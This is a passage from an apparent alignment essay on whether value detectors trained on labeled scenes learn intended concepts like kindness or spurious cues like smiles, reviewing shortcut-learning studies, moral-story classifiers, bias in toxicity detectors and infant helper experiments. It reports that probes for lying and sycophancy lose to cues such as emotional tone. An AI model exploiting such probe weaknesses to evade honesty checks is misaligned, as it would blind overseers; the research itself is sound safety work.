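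The right-hand column can also make complete correlation look less harmful than it is, because the new last layer was trained on conflict cases even though the original network never was.

The network also may not have learned about birds from this task, because it had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. The researchers compared networks that had skipped one of the two stages of training. Accuracy on the worst group was 53.9% for a network trained only on Waterbirds before its last layer was retrained, and 88.7% for one trained only on ImageNet. Most of the useful knowledge therefore came from the earlier, broader training. This is mildly encouraging for Byrnes's plan, in which the AI also learns about the world before anyone attaches a value to anything.

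Another experiment used a network without that earlier learning. Each picture had a simple digit in the top half and something harder in the bottom half, and during training the two halves always agreed. The network relied entirely on the top digit, and its worst-group accuracy was 0%. With a new last layer, it could still classify the bottom half well when that half showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but much less well when it showed a car or a truck. As a control, the researchers used a network trained only on the simple digits. Its features worked about as well as the first network's for the clothing and the vehicles, so in those two cases there is little sign that the first network had learned anything specific about the harder half.

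### When a new readout fails

A linear readout can use a concept only if it can separate the concept from the cue. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied last-layer retraining to photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign lesions had a colored patch stuck to the skin nearby, and none of the malignant ones did. Retraining raised accuracy on malignant lesions from 64% to 86% but lowered accuracy on benign lesions without a patch from 94% to 78%.

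Le and colleagues then looked at individual neurons in the layer that feeds the last one. Some responded to the lesion and others to the patch, and retraining mostly kept the first kind and dropped the second. But some neurons responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. The retrained last layer still used some of these mixed neurons, so the shortcut partly survived. This evidence comes from a few example images and from maps of where each neuron responds, which Le and colleagues admit may be inaccurate. But the same problem could easily arise with values. Suppose part of a world-model responds to kindness in general, but mainly to smiles when people are smiling. A weighted sum can't separate the two responses. It can only leave that part out, or cancel the response to smiles if other responses make that possible.

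The new last layer may need better examples, or it may only need to be trained again from scratch. Earlier researchers had found that retraining helped even when the second set of examples had the same imbalance as the first. If this holds for value detectors, engineers could use ordinary labeled scenes without searching for conflict cases. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* by varying the ratio of rare to common combinations from 1:20 to 1:1, separately for the original training and the retraining, while keeping the total amount of data constant.

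Retraining the last layer gave significant gains only when the second training set was better balanced than the first. The retrained layer then generally did about as well as a whole network trained at that balance. Hill and colleagues attribute the earlier successes mostly to steps that unintentionally improved the balance. For instance, one method gave extra weight to the examples that the first network got wrong, which tend to be conflict cases.

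So a good representation doesn't make a readout ignore the cue. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) also proves that a simplified network, early in training, learns a frequent, strong cue faster than the intended feature. If the same holds in the labeled-video proposal, it would happen mainly in the thought assessor, since the labels don't train the world-model. The world-model could already contain the concept of kindness while the assessor learned to respond to smiles.

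Kirichenko and colleagues could balance their bird images across backgrounds because they knew that the background was the cue. With a few hundred labeled scenes of kindness, engineers could probably balance for smiles in the same way. They would also have to balance for laughter, sunshine, soft voices, the presence of children and anything else that tends to accompany kindness on YouTube, including cues that nobody has thought to list.

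## Which cue a detector learns when several fit the labels

An overlooked cue does harm only if the detector learns it, and a detector doesn't learn every cue that fits the labels. If kindness, smiles and sunshine all match the labels in the training scenes, the labels alone don't determine how much weight the detector gives each one. A short calculation shows what else determines the weights in a linear probe.

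### One concept and one cue

Let C be the intended concept, with C = +1 for a scene that shows a kind act and −1 for any other scene. Let S be the cue, with S = +1 if people are smiling and −1 if they aren't. Suppose kindness shifts the world-model's activations by a distance a in one direction, and a smile shifts them by a distance b in another direction, at right angles to the first. If the probe puts a weight p on the kindness direction and q on the smile direction, its score is

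score = paC + qbS

In the training scenes the correlation is complete, so C and S both equal the label every time. The probe then reproduces all the labels exactly if

pa + qb = 1

Many pairs of weights satisfy this equation. If a = 1 and b = 3, a smile shifts the activations three times as far as kindness does. A probe with p = 1 and q = 0 then responds only to kindness, and one with p = 0 and q = 1/3 responds only to smiles. Both classify every training scene correctly.

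Training breaks the tie in favor of small weights. Engineers often add a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, which has this effect directly. Gradient descent, which makes many small corrections to the weights, does the same without any penalty if it starts from zero. A larger feature has more effect on the score, so each correction changes p and q in proportion to a and b. The probe ends up with the smallest weights that fit the labels:

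p = a/(a² + b²) and q = b/(a² + b²)

Its score for any scene, including new ones, is therefore

score = (a²C + b²S)/(a² + b²)

Each size is squared because it enters the score twice, once in the activations and once in the weight. With a = 1 and b = 3, a kind act without a smile scores (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, and an unkind act with a smile scores +0.8. The probe gives kindness some weight but gets every conflict case wrong. If the sizes were swapped, a probe trained on the same labels would get every conflict case right. So when the features are completely correlated in training, their relative sizes determine whether the probe relies mainly on the shortcut.

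The two directions are at right angles only for convenience. If they overlap, the score of a conflict case becomes more or less extreme but keeps its sign. Real activations also vary for many other reasons, so a feature's size means its shift relative to that background variation.

Small cues can also add up. Suppose kindness has size 1, and smiles, laughter, soft voices and sunshine each have size 0.6 and appear in every kind scene and no others. Each cue's squared size is 0.36, so the four together have a weight of 1.44, compared with 1 for kindness. A kind act that lacks only the smile still scores about +0.7. A kind act that lacks all four cues, such as one by a brusque, unsmiling person in the rain, scores about −0.2, and an engineer who tested the cues one at a time would miss this error.

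### Simple features and available features

Researchers knew long before this that networks rely on some features more than others when several fit the labels. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, attributed this to a bias toward simple features. They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces needed in the boundary between the two classes. If positive examples all have high values of the feature and negative examples all have low values, the boundary needs one piece. If positive and negative examples alternate in five bands along the feature, it needs four.

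One of Shah and colleagues' artificial datasets had 50 features, each of which could predict the label perfectly. One feature was simple, and the other 49 had five alternating bands. The networks relied only on the simple one. Shah and colleagues got the same result with pictures of a handwritten digit above a car or a truck, a kind of picture that Kirichenko and colleagues later used. Shuffling the digits between pictures reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling the vehicles did not change it.

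The networks relied on the simple feature even when it was less accurate. In a variant of the first dataset, they used it although it allowed at most 95% accuracy and the banded features allowed 100%.

These are extreme results from datasets designed to produce them. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, pointed out that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial data because features are easier to define there. They rigorously defined simplicity bias for networks with one hidden layer and established that it occurs in them. A network can also still represent a feature it ignores, which is why *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* retrains the last layer to measure how much a network still represents.

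Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguished a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it from the input). They generated data with an intended feature that gave the right label 90% of the time and a shortcut that was at most equally reliable, then made the shortcut more available, for instance by enlarging it. When the two were equally predictive, networks favored the more available one. If the shortcut was enlarged enough, they favored it even when it was less predictive. Deeper networks had a stronger bias toward the more available feature.

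Hermann and colleagues found the same thing with pictures. They drew a circle and a square whose colors indicated the label, and a standard image classifier relied too much on whichever shape covered more pixels. This may be one reason classifiers so often use the background in photographs of animals, where the background usually covers more pixels than the animal does.

They also found that linear models were relatively unbiased, and proved for a simplified case that linear networks have no availability bias at all. This is consistent with the calculation about smiles, because their two features often disagreed in training and there were 3,200 examples of only 100 numbers each. The labels therefore largely determined the right weights, and a linear model can compensate for a large feature by giving it a small weight. In the smile example, one correctly labeled conflict case would add the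 equation pa − qb = 1, which leaves p = 1/a and q = 0 as the only exact solution. Size decides the outcome only when many different weights fit the labels, as happens when the correlation is complete or when a probe has thousands of weights and a few dozen examples. A heavy penalty on the weights can have a similar effect, because the probe with the lowest total penalty may have smaller weights but get a few conflict cases wrong.

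A thought assessor that computes something more complicated than a weighted sum wouldn't have even this protection. In Hermann and colleagues' experiments, adding a single nonlinear layer was enough to produce the bias. A cue's availability and its correlation with the label may also be harder to separate in practice than in those experiments. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut became more available, by the paper's own measure, as its correlation with the intended label increased.

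That measure can also miss the slower shortcut when several are present. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* describes a network that was trained only on the pictures of waterbirds and landbirds and learned two shortcuts, one faster than the intended feature and one more slowly.

### Thirty-seven features in competition

Most of this evidence concerns colors, shapes and artificial numbers. A 2026 study of text classifiers is much more relevant to value detectors, because the 37 features it compared included lying, harmfulness and sycophancy (going along with a user's false claim). The others included the passage's language and emotional tone, and whether it was in the first person, contained computer code, or was in leetspeak, which replaces some letters with digits.

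The researchers tested which of two features a classifier learns when both fit the labels. For example, they trained a classifier to distinguish Spanish passages containing code from English prose, then tested it on Spanish prose and English code, where the two features point to opposite labels. They could build all four kinds of passage for 663 of the 666 possible pairs of features. They trained on each pair in both orientations (Spanish code against English prose, then English code against Spanish prose), which made 1,326 tests. One language model wrote the passages, using the same topics for both classes, and another checked that each passage had the right features.

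They ran the contests on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, using two kinds of classifier. One was a linear probe on the model's activations, averaged over the whole passage. The other was the model itself, with all of its weights fine-tuned to answer with the right label.

To measure who won, they took the classifier's log-odds in favor of feature A over feature B and averaged them over the two kinds of conflict case. The result, D(A,B), is positive if the classifier follows A and negative if it follows B. It turned out that one number per feature, its strength s, was enough to predict most of these results:

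D(A,B) ≈ s(A) − s(B)

Chess ratings work in much the same way, with the difference between two players' ratings predicting the result. A margin of 5 nats corresponds to odds of about 150 to 1. To test the formula, the researchers estimated the strengths without one pair and predicted the result for that pair.

| | Linear probe | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the variation in margins that the formula explains (R²) | 0.85 | 0.74 |
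| Winner predicted correctly | 96.5% | 92.4% |
| If A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C | 99.7% | 98.4% |
| Correlation of the ranking with rankings from four other models | 0.98–0.99 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Average effect of making the losing feature more intense | 0.22 nats | 3.7 nats |

For the probe, a feature's strength roughly tracked how far it shifted the averaged activations, as the calculation about smiles predicts. Leetspeak and language, which affect nearly every word, were among the strongest features. Lying, harmfulness, sycophancy and whether the writer refers to being an AI were among the weakest. Lying and sycophancy ranked near the bottom at every layer the probe read, though harmfulness's rank varied more in the middle layers.

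Making the lies more blatant hardly helped. In one test, every sentence of the false passages was a dramatic lie. One passage claimed in a flat tone that underground clockwork engines in the Atlantic cause the tides, and the classifier still sorted it by its lack of emotion. Making the losing feature more intense changed which feature won in only one of the 663 probe contests.

This is a problem for honesty detectors in particular, but the averaging may cause part of it, because it favors a property visible in every word over one that depends on a few claims. The labeled videos have a similar problem, since sunshine can fill a whole scene while the kind act lasts a few seconds. Labeling the videos second by second would help, but the sunshine would still be present during the kind act.

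### Naming the intended feature

People who train a detector usually know what they want it to detect, so the researchers tried naming that feature in an instruction before each passage. For example, one instruction told the model to classify the passage by how many specific figures it contained and to ignore everything else. Fine-tuned models relied more on the named feature in the large majority of cases, including most of those where they had favored a competing feature. They relied less on some of the strongest features when those were named, perhaps because there was little room for an increase.

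The instruction barely changed the probe's output. The probe read activations from the passage after the model had processed the instruction, so the instruction could have affected them, but the model represented the passage in almost the same way as before. The instruction mainly changed the answer the model would give.

A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, did better when fine-tuned. All the safety-related features became stronger, especially harmfulness, and naming the intended feature now worked well even for lying. Probes generally gained less. Model size also had little effect on the probes' ranking in the other comparisons, which included a 32-billion-parameter model.

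The probe results are more relevant to Byrnes's proposal than the fine-tuning results, because his labels train only the assessor and leave the world-model alone, whereas fine-tuning changes the model's representation to suit the labels. A simple readout also has no obvious way to take an instruction. A design that asked the AI whether an act was honest and used its answer as the label might benefit from naming, but it would depend on the AI answering truthfully.

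When two features were about equally strong, roughly 40% of fine-tuning runs produced a classifier that gave the same label to nearly everything. Which feature a model learned sometimes depended on how the two were paired. A model trained to separate confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones learned mood, but one trained to separate confident, sad passages from hedged, happy ones learned confidence.

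The researchers also added a third kind of passage to the training data, labeled according to the weaker feature, and tested on the remaining kind. This worked in 69% of cases. It failed systematically when the gap in strength was more than about 12.7 nats, and the failures were largely confined to features such as lying, where extra labels were most needed.

A human designed the study's experiments, but AI mostly carried them out, partly through an automated research system developed at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Nobody reviewed the code in detail, and the researchers only spot-checked the passages. They think at least one of their conclusions is probably wrong, but put the chance that the overall story is right at around 80%. When they extended the method from two competing features to six, the probes and fine-tuning agreed less. Real scenes contain far more than two cues,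 so the strengths may predict less there. I trust the low rank of lying more than any particular number, since lying ranked low at every depth and also when the lies were exaggerated.

### A detector that starts in the right place

Starting a detector on the intended concept, and using the labels only to refine it, may not prevent it from learning another cue that fits the labels. In *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024) used CLIP, an OpenAI model that represents images and text in the same space, so that the words "fire truck" have a position among the pictures. For each class of object, they set a linear detector's initial weights to the position of the class's name, then trained it on labeled photographs. The weights drifted away from the name and toward things that tend to accompany the object, such as firemen.

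They confirmed the effect in a version of CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet, using 1,000 images generated from each text description. The model recognized a peafowl in every image made from "a photo of a peafowl". For "firemen and a peafowl", it recognized the bird in 5.3% of the images and labeled 93.4% as fire trucks.

The example with smiles suggests why starting with the right cue isn't enough. A probe with p = 1 and q = 0 uses only kindness and gets all the training labels right. Its accuracy on those scenes stays at 100% throughout training, but the usual classifier loss keeps falling as correct scores become more extreme, so training continues. Each further step adds three times as much weight to smiles as to kindness. By the time the score of a kind, smiling scene has risen from 1 to 2.25, a kind act without a smile scores zero, and with more training it scores as unkind.

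This favors Byrnes's later plan over training an assessor on many labels. In that plan, engineers find the concept of flourishing and attach a value to it directly. It also means that if they refine the result with labels, more training could make it worse.

### Cues that rarely appear

Smiles are an obvious candidate for a shortcut because they are so common. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) tested how rare a cue can be and still lower accuracy. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on 24,862 short excerpts from movie reviews to tell positive reviews from negative ones. In a few excerpts, they replaced an actor's name so that one actor appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. They then swapped the names in about 10,000 new reviews. The table gives the accuracy when 0.3% of the training reviews, about 75, contained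 the cue.

| Test review | Original actor | Actor from positive reviews | Actor from negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 84.1% | 96.8% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 69.9% | 33.4% | 87.4% |

A name that conflicted with the review lowered accuracy by 33 percentage points on average. When 1% of the training reviews contained the cue, the model misclassified every review with a conflicting name. The effect was still significant when only 0.1% of the training reviews contained the cue.

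Eshuijs and colleagues also varied the cue's purity, the share of its appearances that have the matching label. When each actor appeared in 0.1% of the reviews and purity was 80%, accuracy on conflicting reviews still fell by 4 points. At that frequency, an actor appears in about 25 training reviews. About 20 of these match, and the 5 or so that conflict weakened the shortcut but didn't remove it.

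The model had ample opportunity to learn the intended concept, since more than 99% of the training reviews did not contain the cue. But it classified only 77% of the original reviews correctly, so a name that reliably predicted the label was useful whenever the text was hard to classify. Eshuijs and colleagues found a few components in the later layers that responded to the names and pushed the answer toward one label, in effect before the model had taken the whole review into account. A model that classified reviews more accurately might rely less on names, but kindness is probably harder to judge than whether somebody liked a film.

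In the labeled videos, the equivalent could be a presenter who appears in a few dozen clips, always doing something generous. Held-out clips from the same source would hardly reveal that the detector relies on the presenter, who would be rare there too and generous whenever present. Even if engineers balanced the data for common cues such as smiles and sunshine, the detector could still give a high score to anything the presenter does.

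### Consequences for the dispute over bias

Yudkowsky argued that a learner's bias determines which rule it learns, and that this bias may not match ours. Belrose and Pope replied that counting the possible rules gives no reason to expect a bad one. We can observe the bias directly by training a detector on labels that several features fit. A linear probe trained this way relies mainly on the feature that shifts the activations most, and the size of that shift has no particular connection to what people care about.

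For lying and sycophancy, the mismatch Yudkowsky feared seems to exist, although the competing rules are ordinary ones like emotional tone, not the vast number of bizarre concepts he counted. His pessimism about adding labels fits lying much better than it fits the other cases, and it looks too strong as a general claim, since one more kind of example was enough in most of the contests between cues.

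The bias is also more regular than his argument suggests. The same features prevailed in models from different families, and a single number per feature predicted which one a probe would learn in nearly all cases. An engineer who suspects a particular cue could therefore measure its size in the world-model before training a detector. However, this regularity also means that probes trained in the same way will tend to share a fault. The 100 versions of BERT differed widely in how much they relied on gender stereotypes, so comparing them would have revealed a problem. Comparing a hundred probes that all follow emotional tone would not, because they would agree with each other.

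Legg and Wentworth give reasons to expect a good world-model to contain concepts like kindness, and they may well be right. But a concept can be useful for prediction and still shift the activations very little. A model that predicts text must represent which language the text is in at every word, while whether a claim is false may affect its predictions for only a few sentences. Similarly, a world-model that learns from video would have to represent the light and the camera in every frame, and those might be much easier for a detector trained on a few hundred labels to pick up than whether somebody is being kind.

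## Faces, words and people present: evidence on detectors of kindness and harm

In the examples so far, smiles matched kindness in 95% or 100% of scenes. Real smiles are a much weaker guide, even to whether someone is happy. This matters especially for Hibbard's proposal, which relied partly on faces.

### Smiles and scowls

In 2019 the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed more than 1,000 published findings about facial movements and emotions. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, they concluded that happiness can't be confidently inferred from a smile, or anger from a scowl, and added that much current technology is meant to make such inferences.

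People seldom make the standard facial expression for the emotion they feel. Emotion Researcher's *Moving on from the Basic Emotion Theory of Facial Expressions* cites a 2012 study by Gaspar and Esteves, who recorded 3-year-olds during emotional episodes. The children's faces moved a lot but matched the standard expression in only 27% of episodes of joy, 11% of fear, 5% of surprise and none of anger.

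These figures give a rough idea of how well a detector could do. Suppose a joy detector responds only to the standard smile and, generously, that children never make that face without feeling joy. The detector gives a high score to 27% of the joyful episodes and the same low score to everything else. Its AUROC is then 0.27 + 0.73 × 0.5, or about 0.64, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. An anger detector that worked the same way would get 0.5 at best.

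Labeled videos would contain many performances, and even actors' faces show most emotions inconsistently. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* describes a test with photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 categories of emotion, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with moderate reliability and specificity, meaning that they fairly often made the same kind of face for each of these emotions and fairly rarely made it for others. The emotion that people saw in a photograph also depended on whether they had read the scenario. So smiles are probably among the best facial cues, though still not very good ones.

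*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* provides more favorable evidence from people's reactions to 2,185 evocative videos in North America, Europe and Japan. When averaged over viewers, facial movements predicted people's feelings about each video very accurately. But individuals varied a lot, and a detector can't average over many people when a scene contains only two.

Byrnes discusses the dispute in *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions*. Ekman is the psychologist best known for arguing that basic emotions have universal facial expressions. Byrnes points out that situations and expressions are positively but imperfectly correlated, which lets both sides claim to be right. An imperfect correlation is the worst case for a value detector. With enough training examples, a detector would learn to ignore smiles if they had nothing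 to do with happiness, and relying on them would do no harm if they matched it perfectly everywhere.

Faces may mainly convey how pleasant a feeling is. *Beyond Valence and Arousal* discusses studies in which people from indigenous communities described facial expressions in their own words. They agreed with people from other cultures about how pleasant and intense the emotion was, but not about which emotion it was. The paper doesn't rule out that sensitive cameras and better statistics could detect more than the human eye does, as Hibbard expected. But a detector that learned mostly pleasantness would be even further from detecting kindness than one that learned happiness. It could mistake a nurse's injection for harm because the child cries, or a con artist's fraud for kindness because the victim smiles.

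### Stories with happy endings

Pictures can also contain words that match their labels. In the HappyFaces benchmark, the smiling faces have the word "HAPPY" written on them. Shortcut cues in text are often harder to notice, and they can remain even after people try to remove them.

For *Moral Stories*, Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues (2020) paid crowdworkers to write short stories in which somebody pursues the same goal in a moral and an immoral way. In one story, the norm is that people should keep their pets on a leash, and James wants to tire out his border collie. In the moral version, he walks her on her leash for an hour, and she flops on the floor when they get home. In the immoral version, he lets her off the leash, and she jumps on a pedestrian, who threatens to call animal control. The researchers collected about 14,000 stories and kept 12,000 after checking them.

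They then trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, to tell moral actions from immoral ones. They had already tried to remove one cue, by telling the writers to avoid morally charged words such as "assaulted" and "steal" when describing actions. They also divided the stories into training and test sets in three different ways, each meant to make the test harder:

- **Unfamiliar norms.** The test stories were about the norms least similar to the rest.
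- **No telltale words.** The researchers listed 100 words that occurred mostly in moral or mostly in immoral actions. The test stories contained none of them, while the training stories averaged 2.6.
- **Similar wording.** The test stories were those whose two actions were worded most alike.

The table gives the accuracy on each test set.

| What the classifier read | Unfamiliar norms | No telltale words | Similar wording |
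|---|---|---|---|
| Action only | 84% | 79% | 80% |
| Action and norm | 92% | 88% | 87% |
| Action, norm, situation and goal | 93% | 92% | 90% |
| All of these and the consequence | 99% | 99% | 99% |

The high accuracy in the bottom row is the least trustworthy of the four results. Accuracy was still 98–99% when the classifier was given only the action and its consequence, without the norm or the situation. Emelin and colleagues explain that the writers tended to give moral actions good consequences and immoral actions bad ones, so the classifier could get nearly every answer right by checking whether the consequence was good.

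Nobody had asked the writers for happy endings, and the researchers remark that the pattern emerged naturally and is arguably mostly true to life. That's fair, so a detector relying on endings would often be right outside the dataset too. But it would be wrong about a dog that runs loose and bothers nobody, or a lie that is never discovered and leaves everyone content. The classifier did so well with the endings that few of the 12,000 stories can have been like this.

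The videos in the labeled-video proposal would probably contain the same cue. People who upload a video of a kind act usually include the recipient's grateful reaction, and annotators may well include it in the seconds they mark. People are probably less likely to upload videos of kind acts that go unnoticed or annoy the recipient.

The results for telltale words are more encouraging. Given only the action, the classifier still got 79% right when none of the 100 words was present, so it must have learned a good deal besides them. The gap between this test set and the one with unfamiliar norms also shrank from five percentage points to one as the classifier also received the norm and the situation, though the two sets contain different stories, so the gap is only a rough measure. We would expect this if a detector relies on cues most when it can't reliably detect the intended concept.

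However, this test only removes the telltale words. It doesn't include stories in which those words point to the wrong label. A classifier that gets 79% without the words could do much worse on stories in which a kind person does something usually labeled immoral, as the smile-only detector did on conflict cases.

The test with similar wording has a different weakness. The two actions in each test story still differed in much of their wording, because the researchers selected them from existing stories and didn't edit them to be alike. On a scale where 0 means identical wording, they were 0.46 apart on average, compared with 0.85 in training.

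The happy endings may also explain most of another result. Emelin and colleagues trained classifiers to judge whether a given consequence followed from a given action, and created the wrong answers by swapping the consequences of the two actions in a story. On the set with unfamiliar norms, accuracy was 88% with the action alone and 95% with the full context. But a classifier could get many of these right by pairing good actions with good endings. Suppose it can use an ending's tone to tell whether it belongs to the moral or the immoral action 98% of the time, and can recognize a moral action 84% of the time, as in the table. If the errors are independent, matching the two gives the right answer about 83% of the time. With the full context, the same calculation gives 91%. Only the remaining four or five points would require knowledge of which actions lead to which consequences.

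### Moral labels and sentiment

If endings and tone are the problem, the next question is whether more labels would fix it. In *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) compared how well classifiers learn moral categories and sentiment. The moral categories came from the psychological theory that Reblitz-Richardson used for his six probes, and the sentiment data came from a standard benchmark of positive and negative sentences.

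When BERT was trained on 7,500 examples, the gap between its accuracy on the training examples and on new ones was much larger for moral categories than for sentiment. The researchers then simplified the moral task to two classes and raised the number of examples in steps from 1,000 to 210,000. Accuracy on sentiment kept improving and approached 100%, but accuracy on one of the two moral datasets didn't improve, and on the other it rose only slightly.

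Liu and colleagues argue that this happens because situations with the same moral label can have almost nothing else in common. Their examples include "Kicking a kid out of his birthday party" and "Not telling my mom I smoke weed", both labeled as subverting authority. A language model represents texts as similar when they use words in similar ways, so it has no ready-made feature for what these two share. It will tend to label a new situation correctly only if it has seen a similar one.

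This is plausible, but noisy labels could produce the same plateau. Many people would call throwing a child out of his own birthday party unkind or unfair, and wouldn't think of authority. If the labelers often disagree like this, no amount of data can bring accuracy close to 100%. The researchers reply that difficulty can't be the main cause, because the classifier quickly learned nearly all the training labels in some versions of the task. But networks can memorize inconsistent labels too, so fitting the training data doesn't rule out noisy labels as the cause.

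They also examined two larger language models, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, after fine-tuning them to judge situations or to state a moral rule for them. For each new situation, they ranked a sample of training situations, partly by similarity to the new one. In 91% to nearly 100% of cases, the model was more inclined to give the answers paired with situations in the upper half of the ranking. This doesn't necessarily show that the models rely on similar cases, because the ranking also took into account how likely the model was to give each training answer in its original situation. A stock answer such as "you shouldn't" would be likely in its original situation and in most new ones, so it could produce this pattern even if similarity had no effect.

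Whatever the cause, a classifier learned sentiment easily but learned little about moral categories from the same examples. When labels for kindness also match the sentiment of a scene, as they did in nearly all of the crowdworkers' stories, a detector is likely to learn sentiment more easily than kindness. The contests between 37 features also support this, since probes sorted blatant lies by their emotional tone.

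### Who is in the scene

Detectors of harm also react to who is involved. The toxicity detectors that Kirichenko and colleagues retrained had this fault, which was already well known. Dixon and colleagues described it in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2018), using comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" occurred in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall, so a comment containing it was six times as likely to be toxic as the average comment in the dataset. A classifier trained on these comments gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences in which people stated their identity. Training it on additional harmless texts that mentioned the same groups reduced these errors.

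That remedy works only if the labels are right. Sap and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that classifiers were up to twice as likely to call a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. The labelers had often made the same mistake. Labelers marked fewer of these tweets as offensive when the researchers drew their attention to the dialect. If labelers follow a cue, more examples from them won't contradict it, because they will mislabel the conflict cases too. Held-out data won't reveal the problem either, since the detector's mistakes will match the labels.

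Hiding sunshine or laughter from a detector would be fine in principle, but hiding who is present could remove part of what makes an act right or wrong. In *Morality is Contextual*, Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025) asked 101 people to judge 300 scenarios, 50 for each of six kinds of act, including euthanasia, stealing and lying for one's own benefit. People could blame the act, support it or stay neutral. In one scenario, a farmer shoots a stranger who is walking toward his barn late at night. About 59% of those who judged it supported the farmer, and 18% blamed him. They would presumably have judged him differently if he had shot a neighbor's child.

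Morlat and colleagues built a system that uses a language model to list features of each scenario and then learns a weight for each feature. It predicted the most common judgment about 60% of the time on average. A language model asked directly was right about 30% of the time, no better than picking one of the three answers at random. The scenarios were deliberately ambiguous and the language models were fairly small, so stronger models might do much better without the extra steps.

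The features show how easily a system can misjudge people. For the farmer, they include "late at night", "rural barn" and "armed attacker". The researchers' summary of the scenario mentions no weapon except the farmer's. If the full version doesn't either, the language model inferred an attack from a stranger, a barn and the time of day. A harm detector that did this would score the shooting as self-defense because of who was there, and the labels might well support that score, since most people sided with the farmer.

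A harm detector's output shouldn't depend on whether somebody is Muslim or speaks a particular dialect, but it should depend on whether they are a child, a patient who has agreed to surgery or a man with a knife. So an engineer can't treat the people in a scene as just another cue to balance. Somebody has to decide which differences between people should count, and the training data needs correctly labeled examples of both those that should and those that shouldn't. Honesty probes have a related problem, because their output can change with the listener and the format of a conversation.

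### Infants and a bouncing climber

Brain-like AI is modeled on the brain, so how children come to tell kindness from cruelty is relevant to it. If they could do it before they had much chance to learn, the brain might contain a built-in value detector, and one trained on labeled scenes would be a poor substitute.

Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom reported in 2007 that infants prefer helpers. They showed 6- and 10-month-olds a wooden character with large googly eyes that tried and failed to climb a steep hill. In some scenes, a helper pushed the climber to the top, and in others, a hinderer pushed it down. Given a choice between the two, most infants reached for the helper. As a control, the researchers replaced the climber with an eyeless block that never moved by itself. The infants then chose the character that pushed the block up as often as the one that pushed it down.

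Scarf, Imuta and colleagues (2012), in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*, noticed that the climber bounced up and down when it reached the top, but never after the hinderer had pushed it. The climber also collided with both characters, which infants might dislike. The infants could therefore have been choosing whichever character they associated with the bouncing, without recognizing that it had helped the climber.

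Scarf and colleagues moved the bounce to create conflict cases. When the climber bounced at the bottom of the hill after the hinderer's push, 12 of 16 infants chose the hinderer. When it bounced in both the helping and hindering scenes, the infants split evenly. In a smaller experiment without bouncing, 7 of 8 infants preferred a neutral character, which never touched the climber, to the helper.

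Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, replied that the videos by Scarf and colleagues differed from hers in more than the bounce. In her videos, the climber's pupils were fixed so that it always looked uphill, but in theirs the pupils were loose, and gravity made the climber look downhill much of the time. Their climber also moved at a constant speed, without seeming to struggle, and kept moving up by itself between the helper's pushes. Infants who couldn't tell that it wanted to reach the top had no reason to see the helper as helpful.

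She showed separate groups of infants aged 6 to 11 months her original videos, those of Scarf and colleagues, or new videos that separated the bounce from the direction of the eyes. The table shows every choice between helper and hinderer from the two papers.

| Experiment | Climber's eyes fixed uphill | When the climber bounced | Infants who chose the helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarf and colleagues | No | After the helper's push | 12 of 16 |
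| Scarf and colleagues | No | After the hinderer's push | 4 of 16 |
| Scarf and colleagues | No | After both | 8 of 16 |
| Hamlin, with her original videos | Yes | After the helper's push | 20 of 24 |
| Hamlin, with videos by Scarf and colleagues | No | After the helper's push | 9 of 24 |
| Hamlin, with new videos | Yes | Never | 19 of 25 |
| Hamlin, with new videos | No | After the helper's push | 12 of 25 |

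In Hamlin's experiments, bouncing was neither necessary nor sufficient for a preference, while the direction of the eyes made a large difference. The eyes can't be a simple cue like the bounce, because the climber looked uphill in the hinderer's scenes too. Only the helper pushed the climber in the direction the climber was looking, which comes close to helping somebody reach a goal. But the samples were small, and she excluded about a third of the infants, mostly because they were fussy or didn't complete the procedure properly. She also didn't reproduce the result in the first row, although she used the same videos, so the two laboratories disagree about the results as well as the explanation.

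Later replications cast doubt on the preference itself. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, used animated videos and had detailed advice from Hamlin. Half of their 32 infants reached for the helper. *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025) reports a replication attempt by ManyBabies, a network of laboratories that run the same experiment together, with 37 laboratories and a final sample of 567 infants. Of the infants who watched the helper and hinderer, 49% chose the helper. In the version with a lifeless object, 56% chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed significantly from chance.

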